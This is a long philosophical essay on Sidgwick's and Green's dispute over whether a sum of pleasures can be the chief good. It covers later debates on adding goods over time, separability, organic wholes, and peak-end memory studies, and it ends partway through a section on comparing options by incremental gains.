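Sidgwick first replied to Green on sums of pleasures in the second edition of 1877, in a note at the end of the chapter on empirical hedonism. He says that Green's argument means only that nobody can enjoy a sum of pleasures all at once. He grants that this may be a reason not to make greatest happiness the ultimate end, but says that it does not stop anyone from realising that end in successive parts. The footnote on "chief good" appears in full in the same edition, six years before the *Prolegomena*, so Green's earlier writings must have prompted it. The note on sums cites Green's introduction to Hume and an article in the sixth number of *Mind*. Sidgwick's own article "Hedonism and Ultimate Good" had appeared in the fifth.

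The 1877 note does not compare pleasures with hours and days or distinguish an end from a goal. The passages that cite the *Prolegomena* cannot be older than the third edition of 1884. In the preface to that edition, Sidgwick lists the chapter among those in which he made his most important clarifications. He also argued that year, in the *Mind* article *Green's Ethics*, that the *Prolegomena* contains no clear and consistent ethical system. He revised the chapter again during his last illness, for the sixth edition of 1901. The prefaces do not list the sentences he changed, so some of the familiar wording may be later than 1884.

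Going by these dates, Green's argument about a receding end came between the two versions of Sidgwick's reply. Green used the second edition, in which Sidgwick had already said that people can realise the greatest happiness in parts. That may be why Green went on to argue that no part brings anyone nearer to the whole. Sidgwick's distinction between an end and a goal answers this later argument.

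Sidgwick's later reply to Green also leaves out the 1877 note's discussion of infinite time. In the note, he argued that it makes no difference if the pleasures go on for ever. He thought that people can compare two infinite series of finite quantities as long as they know how the corresponding terms are related. If the man could expect 3 units a week for ever after either holiday, plan A would still be better by 1. When people cannot foresee what happens after a certain date, they can only reckon with what they do foresee. Both points are sensible, but the first is too simple. If one series alternates 5, 3, 5, 3 for ever and another alternates 3, 5, 3, 5, the first is ahead by 2 after every odd week and level after every even one, so knowing every term does not tell us which is better.

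### What "greatest" and "rational" assume

Sidgwick's reply comes from his discussion of egoism and so concerns one person's happiness, whereas Green's argument about a receding end concerned the pleasure of all sentient beings. Much of the reply still applies to Green's argument, since an action can raise or lower everyone's total happiness just as it can one person's. But Sidgwick also writes of "maximum" happiness without showing that a maximum always exists.

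In discussing utilitarianism, Sidgwick assumes that there is a greatest total of happiness. He says that population should increase until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. Ten people averaging 5 units have 50 units in all, twelve averaging 4.5 have 54, and twenty averaging 2 have 40, so Sidgwick would choose the population of twelve. If numbers could rise for ever without lowering the average, however, there would be no greatest total to aim at, as with the endless extra years of life.

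Sidgwick's reply also does not resolve Green's doubt about whether people can judge it reasonable to want more pleasure without some idea of a best state of existence. Sidgwick defines an end as an object of *rational* aim, so his definition relies on the judgment Green questioned.

In Book III, Sidgwick defends making happiness the ultimate end by appealing to readers' own considered judgment. He says that when we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he borrows from the eighteenth-century bishop and moralist Joseph Butler, we can justify the importance we give to things such as knowledge and beauty only by their contribution to the happiness of sentient beings. A reader could accept this claim about which things are good in themselves and still wonder whether judging that more happiness is better requires some idea, however vague, of what would be best.

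## How scholars interpret the disagreement

Historians disagree about how much of this dispute was about sums. David Brink thinks that Green's best-known argument about sums did not apply to Sidgwick, and that the two men disagreed over whether anything except experience is good in itself. Other scholars compare both men with Aristotle, from whom the idea of a chief good came. Sidgwick thought the main fault lay in Green's ideal.

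### Which hedonists Green had in mind

Brink published a book on Green and a new edition of the *Prolegomena* in 2003. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Green, which follows the book closely, reads §221 of the *Prolegomena* as arguing that the two forms of hedonism are inconsistent, because people who desired only pleasant feelings could not aim at the largest sum of them.

This is not a problem for Sidgwick, who held only ethical hedonism. In a review of Brink's *Perfectionism and the Common Good*, Schultz adds that Green himself recognised that Sidgwick rejected psychological hedonism.

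The text supports Brink, since Green concedes the point in §358. But in the same passage Green argues, against utilitarians who have given up psychological hedonism, that the total of pleasure is never complete. So Sidgwick did have an objection about sums to answer.

### Whether only experience is good in itself

On Brink's interpretation, the deeper question is whether a person's own states of consciousness are the only things she has reason to want for their own sake. Suppose an engineer spends ten years improving a town's drains and then retires abroad. In one version, the drains work for another twenty years. In the other, they fail after one year, but friends write to him that all is well to spare his feelings. His experiences are the same in both versions, so according to Sidgwick, the engineer's own good is the same, although the townspeople are much worse off in the second. Green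 counts a person's activities and relations to other members of the community as part of his good, so he can say that the engineer himself has lost something.

This example does not depend on whether goods add up, so someone who agrees with Green about the engineer could still prefer twenty years of working drains to one. Hastings Rashdall, an Oxford philosopher of the next generation, combined the two positions in roughly this way. He believed that knowledge and virtue are good in themselves, as well as pleasure, and that right actions are those that produce the most good, so he rejected hedonism without rejecting totals. The Stanford entry lists him among the idealists who developed Green's views, but Schultz, following Thomas Hurka, says that Rashdall in effect saw his perfectionism as a further effort in Sidgwick's research project.

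Brink considers whether Green could be read as a utilitarian who wants to maximise human perfection instead of pleasure. He thinks much of Green's criticism of hedonism would fit this reading, but he sees two obstacles. First, Green derives concern for the common good from a more basic demand that each person realise himself. Second, utilitarians give everyone's good equal weight. Green sometimes seems to agree, but his argument for the common good makes a person's concern for others depend on the strength of his relationships with them.

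The second obstacle would change how Green ranks actions but not prevent him from ranking them. Suppose a man can pay for the schooling of his nephew, which would do 4 units of good, or of a stranger's child, which would do 5. A utilitarian would tell him to help the stranger's child. If his tie to his nephew doubles the weight he should give to the boy's good, the comparison becomes 8 to 5 and he should help his nephew. In both cases he compares gains and needs no idea of a completed good.

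If the main question is whether only experience is good, neither man settled it. Brink complains that Sidgwick never explains why anyone has reason to care about pleasure. *Sidgwick on desire, pleasure, and the good* (2012), an essay first printed in 1992, asks why Sidgwick thought he had come close to identifying the ultimate good when he admitted that he could not explain in terms of pleasure, to his opponents' satisfaction, the value of some "ideal goods", such as knowledge, virtue and the appreciation of beauty. Schultz replies that Sidgwick was not very pleased with hedonism either and claimed only that it was less unsatisfactory than the alternatives. On Schultz's account, Sidgwick did not think hedonism as evident as the principle that a smaller good now is not preferable to a larger one later.

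That reply makes Sidgwick's position more modest, but it weakens his case against Green. In cases like the engineer example, many people think something besides experience matters, and a hedonist needs to explain why they are wrong.

Brink's interpretation also requires that self-satisfaction, as Green uses the term, not be a feeling. Green distinguished the self-satisfaction that people seek from the pleasure they get on attaining it. Sidgwick thought Green carried the distinction "to an extreme point of subtlety", and noted that other moralists treat self-satisfaction as a kind of pleasure. If they are right, Green's good is a state of consciousness, and he and Sidgwick disagree only about which states are worth having.

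The Stanford entry gives Green a way out. It reconstructs an argument that connects satisfying the self with exercising human capacities:

1. Responsible agents can ask whether a desire is worth acting on, so the self is not identical with any desire or set of desires.
2. The self essentially includes the capacity to examine desires and endorse or reject them.
3. Responsible action expresses the self, so it exercises this capacity.
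4. So the proper aim of a responsible agent is a life that exercises it.

On this account, a kind of activity satisfies the self, not a feeling that follows it. But the fourth step does not obviously follow from the third. A judge exercises impartiality in every trial, but she aims at the right verdict. Similarly, a woman might examine all her desires carefully and decide that she most wants a pleasant life, using her capacity for reflection without making its use her goal.

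### What Aristotle's chief good was like

Terence Irwin had already written an essay on Sidgwick, Green and Aristotle in the same 1992 collection. Schultz, who edited the collection, calls the essay influential and cites it as a precedent for contrasting Sidgwick with Green to show Green's merits. The comparison with Aristotle suggests that Green and Sidgwick may have disagreed about what a final end is, as well as about what is good.

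Green saw himself as continuing a Greek tradition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed with the Greeks that to act on a judgment about what it is best to do is to act on a conception of one's own overall good, and he interpreted that good as self-realisation. He thought the Greeks were wrong to recognise so few people as sharing in the common good.

Sidgwick was more struck by the distance between Greek and modern ethics. *The attractive and the imperative* (2012), also from the 1992 collection, explains two of the differences he saw. Modern writers ask what duty is and what it rests on, whereas Greek writers asked which of the things people think good is truly good, or the highest good. The Greeks also assumed that a rational person would make his own good his supreme aim, while modern writers allow that he might rationally pursue something else, such as duty,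 even against his own good.

These differences do not separate Green from Sidgwick in the passage about sums. Sidgwick's reply is part of his discussion of egoism, so both men are asking a question of the Greek kind. They disagree about whether a series of feelings could answer it.

Green's requirement that a person be able to possess the chief good does not clearly come from Aristotle. Aristotle says that happiness requires a complete life, and he thinks later events can spoil it. His example is Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered for most of his life but lost his sons and his city in old age. Aristotle says that nobody calls a man happy if his life ends that way. If a person could possess the whole of happiness at one time, Priam would have possessed it at fifty, whatever happened afterwards.

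The example does not help Sidgwick much either. If Priam had sixty years worth 5 units each and a final year worth −50, his total would be 250, more than most people could expect. Aristotle would still not call him happy. He seems to judge the life as a whole, including how it ended, rather than add up its years.

In Book X, Aristotle says that pleasure, like seeing, is complete at every moment, because nothing has to come later to finish it. He contrasts seeing with building a temple, which is incomplete until the builders finish. On his view, a pleasure is not incomplete merely because another may follow it, although a sum of pleasures might be incomplete for that reason.

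Scholars of Aristotle also dispute whether his chief good is one activity or a combination of many goods. In the 1960s, W. F. R. Hardie called the first a "dominant" end and the second an "inclusive" end. A dominant end is a single activity that ranks above all others, and for Aristotle it would be contemplation, the exercise of theoretical understanding. An inclusive end contains all the things worth having for their own sake, such as friendship, courage and knowledge.

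The *Nicomachean Ethics* contains evidence both that happiness is a single dominant end and that it includes several goods. In Book I Aristotle says that if there are several virtues, happiness is activity in accordance with the best and most complete of them, and in Book X he argues that contemplation is the highest happiness. Both passages favour the first reading. But he also says that happiness by itself makes life lacking in nothing, which is hard to believe of contemplation alone, since someone who contemplates all day may lack friends.

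J. L. Ackrill, who defended the inclusive interpretation, argued that a person can do one thing for the sake of another because the first is part of the second. A golfer putts for the sake of playing golf, and putting is part of the game rather than a preliminary to it. In the same way, people can value friendship both for itself and for the sake of happiness, if friendship is part of a happy life.

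If the chief good is an inclusive end, it is harder to insist that a person must possess all of it at one time, since nobody can exercise courage, entertain friends and study astronomy in the same moment. A dominant end fits that requirement better, because contemplation, like seeing, is complete while it is going on. But Aristotle says that contemplation makes a human being completely happy only if it lasts for a complete life. Neither interpretation gives Green a chief good that a person can have whole on a given day, or Sidgwick a quantity to maximise.

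Sidgwick suspected early on that Green's Aristotle differed somewhat from the historical one. In an 1870 letter quoted by Schultz, he guessed that Green would happily admit to making Aristotle "Hegelianize", or think like the German idealist G. W. F. Hegel, and would say that Aristotle was worth reading only in that way. Green's appeal to the Greeks is good evidence of what he wanted a chief good to be, but weaker evidence of what Aristotle thought it was.

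### Sidgwick's case against Green's ideal

Brink accuses Sidgwick of failing to engage sympathetically with Green's *Prolegomena*. Schultz thinks this is unfair. Sidgwick read the book twice when he reviewed it. He wrote that its ethical force impressed him the first time, but that on the second reading he could not put it together into "a coherent whole". He also criticised Green in two posthumous volumes of lectures, and Schultz points out that Brink does not mention one of them.

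In "Green's Ethics" (1884), Sidgwick discusses Green's claim that the good is human perfection, in which a divine principle realises itself in people. He asks how philosophy could establish this relation between human beings and God, and how the human spirit could aim at any perfection except more knowledge, which Green treats as too minor to be the moral ideal.

The second question has some force because of how Green describes the eternal mind. He says that all the relations of fact people gradually discover already exist for it, and that a person's growing knowledge is progress towards it (§69). If the divine principle is like that, realising it would seem to mean knowing more. Green has no similar account of how someone becomes more like an eternal mind by being brave or generous. Knowledge also grows by increments, so people would approach this version of Green's ideal in the same way,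 as Sidgwick thought they could approach happiness.

Sidgwick raised a further difficulty about the self in his lectures on Kant. Green says that a person is both an eternal consciousness outside time and a function of an animal organism that changes in time, yet is one indivisible thing. Sidgwick objected that Green had simply asserted both sides of a contradiction. He compared Green's account unfavorably with the Athanasian Creed, a statement of the Christian doctrine of the Trinity, because the Creed does not claim to make its mysteries intelligible.

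Green's demand for a lasting satisfaction requires a self that changes enough to attain its good and is permanent enough to keep it. A self outside time cannot become satisfied, because becoming satisfied is a change. An organism in time can, but its satisfactions come one after another, because it gets hungry again and moves from one task to the next.

Brink suggests that Green should have said that the self is independent of particular experiences but not outside time. Schultz replies that this may be the right answer, but that Green asserted the opposite. If the self is in time, Green also has much less reason to resist Sidgwick's remark that it is hardly surprising if human beings attain their good in parts.

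The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a kind of permanence that would suit a self that exists in time. A person preserves herself over the years when her later actions and intentions depend in the right way on her earlier ones, and the same sort of dependence can connect her with other people. A botanist might spend thirty years surveying the plants of one county, using each year's records to plan the next, and then hand the work to a student. She never has the whole survey at one moment, as she has a good memory, so her good comes in successive parts. But the parts are connected in a way that thirty separate pleasant summers would not be.

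On this interpretation, Green requires that the parts of the good belong together, not that a person possess the good at one time. Sidgwick's reply about hours and days does not answer this requirement. The requirement is more plausible than possession at one time, but milder than Green's own claim that a million past pleasures leave no one better off than a thousand.

### Whether people compete for the good

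Sidgwick also thought that Green moved between a broad and a narrow idea of perfection. In the broad sense, perfection is the exercise of all a person's rational capacities, including scientific and artistic ones, while the narrow sense covers moral capacities, such as devotion to the common good. Green held that people never need to compete for the true good, so someone who works for others makes no real sacrifice.

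According to Schultz, who relies on Brink's summary, Sidgwick thought Green wavered over whether virtuous people really sacrifice themselves because "perfection" could mean either moral perfection or something broader that includes abilities such as music. For example, an elder sister might give up her chance to study music because her family can pay for only one of two gifted daughters. If perfection is moral, she has lost nothing, because her generosity is part of her own good, and her sister could be generous in some other way. If perfection includes musical ability, the sisters were competing, and she has given up something good. Sidgwick believed that Green was entitled at most to the broader sense.

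Brink replies on Green's behalf that the two kinds of perfection are related, because caring about others for their own sake is part of exercising one's rational capacities. The elder sister does make a sacrifice, but she is compensated for it, as someone who gives up a comfortable year is compensated when later years go better.

To judge whether the sister is fully compensated for losing her musical career, Brink has to ask whether what she gains by being generous is worth at least as much as the career. She could not learn this from a picture of complete perfection that contains both generosity and music. She needs to know how much better or worse one choice is than the other, which is the kind of comparison Sidgwick thought a criterion had to provide.

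Brink then concedes most of Sidgwick's point. The time and money a person gives to others are no longer available for developing her own talents, and she may not always gain as much as she loses. He accepts that Green may therefore face a version of what Sidgwick called the dualism of practical reason, in which egoism and utilitarianism both have a claim on reason, and reason cannot settle which should win when they conflict. In Green's case the conflict would be between two parts of a person's own perfection. Schultz takes the concession to show that Sidgwick was right, and adds that Sidgwick did not think the conflict arose only for hedonists.

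### Which criterion gives clearer guidance

Sidgwick thought happiness had a practical advantage over self-realisation because it was a more definite end. According to Brink, this criticism troubled Green, who sometimes answered, as Bradley did, that practical guidance was not important. Brink prefers another answer he finds in Green, that Sidgwick overestimated how much utilitarian calculations can settle and underestimated how much guidance self-realisation can give.

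Sidgwick would have agreed with the first half of that answer. In a letter to his friend H. G. Dakyns, he wrote that as human nature develops, the incalculable part of happiness grows faster than the calculable part. If each part starts at 10 units, and the calculable part grows to 20 while the incalculable part grows to 60, people can calculate more happiness than before, but it makes up a quarter of the total instead of half. A utilitarian might then know that one policy gives 3 more units of calculable happiness and still be unsure which policy is better.

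Brink argues that Green's ideal can guide reform, and points to Green's support for reforms of the franchise, labour regulation and education. Green wanted compulsory, state-funded primary education. Suppose that one education bill would teach 50,000 more children to read and another would teach only 20,000 of those same children, at the same cost and with no other important differences. A perfectionist can see that the first is better without describing a perfect human being or measuring how far either bill would leave the country from that ideal. Brink seems right, but in a case like this the ideal guides reform by showing which bill would develop more human capacities.

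## Whether goods enjoyed at different times can be added

Sidgwick's comparison with hours and days left open whether pleasures have amounts that can be added. Philosophers argued about this question in journals in the 1890s. A century later, economists and psychologists returned to it, asking what a person must believe about whole periods of experience for a sum to rank them correctly.

### A sum of pleasures is not a pleasure

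J. S. Mackenzie, an idealist who wrote the textbook *A Manual of Ethics* (1893), objected that a sum of pleasures is not a pleasure, just as a sum of men is not a man. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is desirable, so they seem to have no reason to desire the sum.

Mackenzie's premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Three loaves are not a loaf, but they are more bread than two loaves. Hedonists who say that only pleasure is good use "pleasure" as people use "bread", for something there can be more or less of. They may be wrong that pleasure comes in amounts, but the comparison with men doesn't show that they are, since ten men are not a man and still have a combined weight.

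Constance Jones, a Cambridge logician who had studied under Sidgwick, defended hedonism against Mackenzie in the *International Journal of Ethics* in 1894 and 1895, ending with the note *"Rational Hedonism" Concluded*. Rashdall, who was not a hedonist, replied to this line of objection in "Can There Be a Sum of Pleasures?" (*Mind*, 1899). He pointed out that it would equally rule out desiring any lasting state. A man who wants to be healthy for the next ten years wants something he will not have at any one moment, and nobody thinks his desire is confused.

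Green might answer that a healthy man has all of his health on Tuesday but only part of his happiness. The man wants to stay healthy, though, and on Tuesday he does not yet have Wednesday's health.

### Adding feelings of different strengths

McTaggart (1901), in *Studies in Hegelian Cosmology*, made a similar point about every good that people have in time. He was a Cambridge idealist who agreed with Hegel that the supreme good is a perfect and timeless harmony of individuals, so he was not trying to defend pleasure as the supreme good. But he argued that as long as people exist in time, perfection or a good will must also appear in a series of states of consciousness, and no single moment will contain all of it. An idealist might reply that the same good will runs through all those states, but a hedonist can say the same of pleasure. McTaggart added that if consciousness ever became timeless,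 pleasure could too, since he found a timeless feeling easier to conceive than a timeless thought or act of will.

He considered a different objection more serious. Pleasure is an intensive quantity, meaning that it has degrees but no separable parts. Someone can saw 20 centimetres off a plank and hold the difference in his hand, because the difference between two lengths is another length. The difference between two temperatures isn't hot, and the difference between two pleasures isn't pleasant. Critics inferred that arithmetic does not apply to pleasures. McTaggart replied in four steps:

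1. Suppose that pleasure A is stronger than pleasure B. The excess of A over B is not *a* pleasure, because nobody could feel it by itself.
2. But the excess is still pleasure, because the amount by which one quantity exceeds another must be an amount of the same thing.
3. So, although nobody can feel the excess separately, there can be a separate pleasure, C, that is equal to it.
4. A is then equal to B and C together, and a hedonist needs nothing more in order to add.

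McTaggart thought that people judge how much greater one pleasure is than another all the time. He was sure that he got more than twice as much pleasure from turtle soup as from pea soup, though he admitted that nobody could say one pleasure was 3.77 times another. He also thought that his perfectionist opponents had to add amounts in the same way. Suppose a boy would learn better manners and better Latin at one school, and gain more industry and bodily vigour at another. A perfectionist choosing between them has to weigh the first two improvements against the other two. Degrees of perfection, like pleasures, are intensive quantities, which have no separable parts, so if such quantities can't be added, perfectionists have the same problem as hedonists.

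Bernard Bosanquet, another idealist, replied to McTaggart in "Hedonism among Idealists" (*Mind*, 1903). He objected to treating an excess of intensity as a separate pleasure of equal size. A strong feeling is not two weak feelings added together, so it is unclear what makes C the right size. A person who knows only that she prefers turtle soup to pea soup, and pea soup to bread, could number the three pleasures 3, 2 and 1, or 30, 2 and 1. Both sets fit her preferences, but the turtle soup is as good as the other two together in the first set and ten times as good as the two together in the second.

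McTaggart assumes that the excess has a definite size and appeals to introspection to find it, but his argument doesn't establish which of these numbers is right. Still, people sometimes have good reason to add intensive quantities. Farmers predict when a crop will ripen by counting degree-days, the number of degrees by which each day's temperature exceeds some base, such as 10°C. Two days at 15°C and one at 20°C give 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 degree-days. This total is not the temperature of anything, but it is useful because a crop's growth depends, roughly, on how warm it is and for how long.

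A sum of pleasures needs a similar justification. The hedonist could ask the diner whether she would exchange the turtle soup for the pea soup followed by some other small pleasure. If she is indifferent, that small pleasure makes up the difference between the two soups. She can answer by comparing two stretches of experience, without having to find one feeling inside another.

### When a ranking amounts to a sum

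Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, justified sums in this way. Economists usually treat utility as the weight that an outcome has in someone's decisions. The three researchers returned to Jeremy Bentham's older use of the word, for how good or bad an experience feels. They called its level at a given moment instant utility, and they proposed a theory of the total utility of episodes that take time, such as a holiday or an operation. The theory rests on three conditions, roughly as follows:

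1. Adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad makes an episode neither better nor worse.
2. Making any moment of an episode feel better never makes the whole episode worse.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole better, and replacing it with an equally good part makes no difference.

They proved that a ranking of episodes satisfies these conditions exactly when it orders them by a total summed over time. If u(t) is how the person feels at time t, the total is the integral of v(u(t)) over the episode. The function v assigns a value to each level of feeling, gives neutral feelings the value 0, and never falls as feelings improve.

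An example shows why these conditions lead to a sum. Suppose a man judges an hour of good conversation to be as good as two hours of quiet reading, and an hour at a concert to be as good as three. He has to choose between an afternoon with one hour at a concert and two hours of reading, and an afternoon with two hours of conversation. By the replacement condition, exchanging the concert for three hours of reading doesn't change the value of the first afternoon, so that afternoon is worth five hours of reading. The same kind of exchange makes the second afternoon worth four.

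Five hours of reading are better than four, because adding a neutral hour, perhaps spent half asleep on a train, to four hours of reading makes no difference, and replacing that neutral hour with a better one, spent reading, improves the whole. So the man should choose the concert. He has added 3 + 1 + 1 and compared the result with 2 + 2, although he only judged whether one stretch of time was as good as another. Pains can be added in the same way. If an hour of toothache followed by two hours of reading is neither good nor bad on the whole, the toothache counts as −2.

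This meets much of Bosanquet's objection. The concert counts as 3 because the man would accept three hours of reading in its place, and hours have parts even if the feeling does not. But the exchanges people would accept can give different values from their ratings of their own feelings. Suppose the woman's figures of 5, 5 and 5 for the job near home and 1, 7 and 9 for the job abroad are ratings of her expected happiness in each year. Suppose also that she judges a year rated 5 to be worth 5 years rated 1, a year rated 7 to be worth only 6, and a year rated 9 only 6.5. The job abroad is then worth 13.5 rather than 17, and the job near home is still worth 15, so her ranking reverses. A sum of ratings can therefore be trusted only as far as the evidence shows that the ratings measure what the years are worth.

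### Separability over time

This argument depends mainly on the replacement condition, which assumes separability over time, meaning that the value of one period does not depend on what happens in the others. Separability is easiest to see with goods that a person has at the same time. The chapter *Separability* in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone for whom being rich contributes 2 units of utility and being famous contributes 1, so being both is worth 3. Adding the values works only if fame adds 1 whether or not the person is rich. If he wants fame only as a consolation for being poor, fame adds 1 to a poor life and nothing to a rich one, so no single number for fame will give the right totals.

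Separability allows people to give some years more weight than others. Suppose the woman gives each year nine-tenths of the weight of the year before. In the original units, the job near home is worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55, and the job abroad is worth 1 + 6.3 + 7.29 = 14.59. These are still sums, and the value she gives to each year does not depend on the other years. The condition about neutral stretches rules out this discounting, because a neutral year inserted at the start would delay the good years and reduce their weight. Anyone who accepts that condition must therefore accept something like Sidgwick's principle that later times count as much as earlier ones.

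Separability applies to feelings, not to the events that cause them. A second helping of cake usually gives less pleasure than the first, but this is consistent with separability because the two helpings produce different feelings, which the hedonist values differently. Separability would fail if the same feeling were worth less because of what came before it.

*Back to Kahneman* (2024) explains that the theory requires an episode to be fully independent of any other episode that might be combined with it, and argues that such episodes may be hard to identify. A wedding, for example, affects how the couple feel for years, through memories and photographs. An episode that ends when the guests go home leaves out much of the wedding's effect on their happiness, but one that includes everything the wedding affects may last the rest of their lives.

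Another argument for adding across time starts from risk. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under certain conditions, the value of a society's prospects is a sum of their values to its members. Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, extended this reasoning from people to times. The principle is, roughly, that if two prospects are equally good for a person at every time, they are equally good for her overall.

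Suppose a coin toss decides how the woman's next two years will go. In one gamble, heads gives her 9 units in both years and tails gives her 1 in both. In another, heads gives her 9 and then 1, and tails gives her 1 and then 9. Both gambles offer an even chance of 9 or 1 in each year, so a principle that considers the years one at a time must rank them equally. But she might prefer the second gamble because it guarantees her one good year. This is again a preference about how the years combine, so the argument from risk will not persuade someone who already rejects separability.

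### Wholes worth more than their parts

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore denied that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole "organic" when the two differ. One of his examples is a person's appreciation of a beautiful object. He thought the object has little value if nobody sees it, and awareness of nothing in particular has little value either, but awareness of the beautiful object could be very good.

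This example does not threaten separability over time, because the person is aware of the object while looking at it. A hedonist or a perfectionist could give the whole experience one value and add it to the value of tomorrow's experiences. Moore's account of punishment is more difficult, because punishment comes after the crime. He thought a criminal's pain, though bad in itself, could make the whole consisting of the crime and the punishment less bad than the crime alone.

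Suppose the crime has a value of −10 and the pain of punishment a value of −4. Adding them gives −14, so the punishment makes things worse. But if the fit between crime and punishment is worth 6, the total is −8, and the punishment improves matters by 2. The same pain inflicted on a blameless man would make things worse by 4. On this view, the value of the painful year depends on what the man did earlier.

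A utilitarian would say that punishment helps only by preventing other crimes or protecting people, and many readers will agree. But even those who accept Moore's view can still compare actions, and Moore held that people ought to produce as much good as they can. He distinguished a thing's value "as a whole", which comes from how its parts combine, from its value "on the whole", which also includes the values of the parts. The figures above follow his method, with −10 and −4 for the parts and 6 for their combination. So his principle still allows values to be added, but the sum includes a value that belongs to no single period.

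### Lives that improve and lives that decline

J. David Velleman argued in "Well-Being and Time" (1991) that the value of a life is not the sum of how well it goes at each moment. He asked readers to imagine one life that begins with deprivation and setbacks and ends in success and a peaceful old age, and another that begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. The two lives might contain equal momentary well-being, but most people would think the improving life better.

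If one life has five stages worth 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 units, and the other has stages worth 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, both total 25. Anyone who accepts the three conditions must rank them equally, since replacing each stage with quiet reading of equal value gives both lives the same total amount of reading. Anyone who prefers the improving life must hold that a good stage is worth more at the end than at the beginning, which denies separability.

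A hedonist can reply that the totals only look equal. People whose lives improve enjoy looking forward and can look back on their early troubles with relief, while people whose lives decline dread what is coming and miss what they have lost. Readers told to imagine equal totals may still count these feelings without noticing. This plausibly explains some of the preference for improvement, but it can't explain all of Velleman's examples.

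In one of Velleman's examples, a couple have ten unhappy years of marriage. In one version they divorce, and each soon finds happiness with someone else. In the other they work through their difficulties and become happy together. Their feelings might be the same in every year of both versions, so the difference does not lie in whether life improves. Velleman thought the second version could be better because later events change what the early troubles meant, making them the basis of the couple's happiness, whereas in the first version they are merely ten bad years.

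Someone who wants to keep the sum can add a separate entry for saving a marriage. If each unhappy year is worth −2 and saving the marriage is worth 6, a couple who save their marriage after ten unhappy years total −14, while a couple who divorce after ten such years total −20. But the 6 can't be assigned until it is known how the marriage turned out. If an entry can depend on everything else in a life, almost any ranking can be written as a sum, and writing it that way no longer provides a method for calculating it one period at a time.

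Even so, denying separability does not bring back Green's requirements. Suppose a woman values three years by adding their units and then adding half the rise from the first year to the last. The job near home is worth 15, since nothing rises. The job abroad is worth 17 plus half of 8, or 21. If its good years came first, as 9, 7 and 1, it would be worth 17 − 4 = 13, and the job near home would rank higher. Her rule gives a complete ranking, although she never has her good all at once and the rule does not describe a best possible life.

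Velleman's view makes incremental gains harder to work out. If the whole shape of her life matters, she may need to know how it went before the job and how it is likely to go afterwards. An action still makes a difference, but the difference is between two whole lives, so she may not be able to find it by looking only at the years that change.

### Cold water and memory

People's liking for good endings might also come from the way memory works. Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson, Charles Schreiber and colleagues tested this in "When More Pain Is Preferred to Less" (1993). They asked 32 male students to go through two unpleasant trials, one with each hand. In the short trial, a student kept his hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same for another 30 seconds while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still painful but less so for most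 of them. Half the students had the short trial first. All of them used their free hand to report their level of discomfort throughout each trial. Later the experimenters told them there would be a third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 participants chose the long trial, although it contained everything in the short one plus another 30 seconds of pain. About 80 per cent of those whose reported pain had fallen during the extra 30 seconds chose it. Kahneman and his co-authors explained this by a peak-end rule, by which people judge a past episode mostly by its worst moment and its last, and give little weight to its length.

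Suppose the pain is −8 for each ten seconds at 14°C and −5 for each ten seconds of the warmer ending. The short trial totals −48 and the long one −63, so the short trial is better by total. The average of the worst and last moments is −8 for the short trial and −6.5 for the long one, so someone who relies on memory will prefer the long trial.

Later studies have mostly found the same pattern with other experiences. Schreiber and Kahneman found it in 2000 with unpleasant noises. In 2003 Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman reported a randomised trial of 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor briefly left the instrument in place without moving it at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made its last moments less painful. Those patients later rated the whole experience 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, against 4.9 for the others. A meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek and colleagues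 (2022) found that the peak and the end together predicted people's later judgments well, and far better than duration. But the average over the whole episode predicted them about equally well, so the evidence that people neglect duration is stronger than the evidence that they attend only to the peak and the end.

A preference based on memory does not show an episode's total utility, because memory may leave out most of it. Kahneman and colleagues therefore distinguish remembered utility from total utility, and attribute the students' preference for more pain to errors in looking back. They can call it an error only by assuming that adding pain to an episode makes it worse, which follows from their conditions. The students' choices cannot prove that assumption, but it is hard to deny here, because the extra half-minute of pain achieved nothing and taught them nothing.

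A milder memory may be worth something. If a colonoscopy patient dreads the next appointment less for years, this could outweigh an extra minute of discomfort. But the additive view can count the reduced dread at the times when the patient feels it. The evidence against adding would be stronger if people who had seen their own moment-by-moment reports, and knew how long each trial lasted, still thought the longer one had been better for them.

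The same habit may affect judgments about whole lives. In 2001 Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi asked people to rate descriptions of lives. People rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly as more desirable than the same life with extra years that were only mildly pleasant. If those years were worth having, adding them should not make the life worse. Readers who prefer Velleman's improving life may be making a similar mistake by judging the whole life by its last stage.

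That explanation does not work for the two marriages, because both begin with the same unhappiness and end with the same happiness. Someone who thinks the couple who stayed together had the better lives is therefore not giving too much weight to the ending. A hedonist has to say that the two versions were equally good for the people in them. Anyone who disagrees has to count something besides how each year felt.

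## Ranking actions when no total is the greatest

Someone willing to add one year's happiness to another's may still doubt whether sums can guide her if they have no maximum. In most choices the lack of a maximum doesn't matter, because she only has to compare what her options would add. It does matter if she has infinitely many options, or if her choice makes a difference forever.

### Why the past cancels out

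The woman with the two job offers gains 2 more units by going abroad than by taking the other job, however happy she has been so far. If her past happiness totals an unknown T, she is comparing T + 17 with T + 15, and T cancels out.

She can get the same answer without working out either total. The job abroad is worse by 4 in the first year, better by 2 in the second and better by 4 in the third, and −4 + 2 + 4 = 2. In general, if option A would give a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ in successive periods, and option B would give b₁, b₂ and so on up to bₙ, the incremental gain from choosing A is:

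(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₙ − bₙ)

A is better than B if this sum is positive, worse if it is negative, and equally good if it is zero. Given separability, she can leave out any period in which the options give the same amount, because it adds nothing to the sum.

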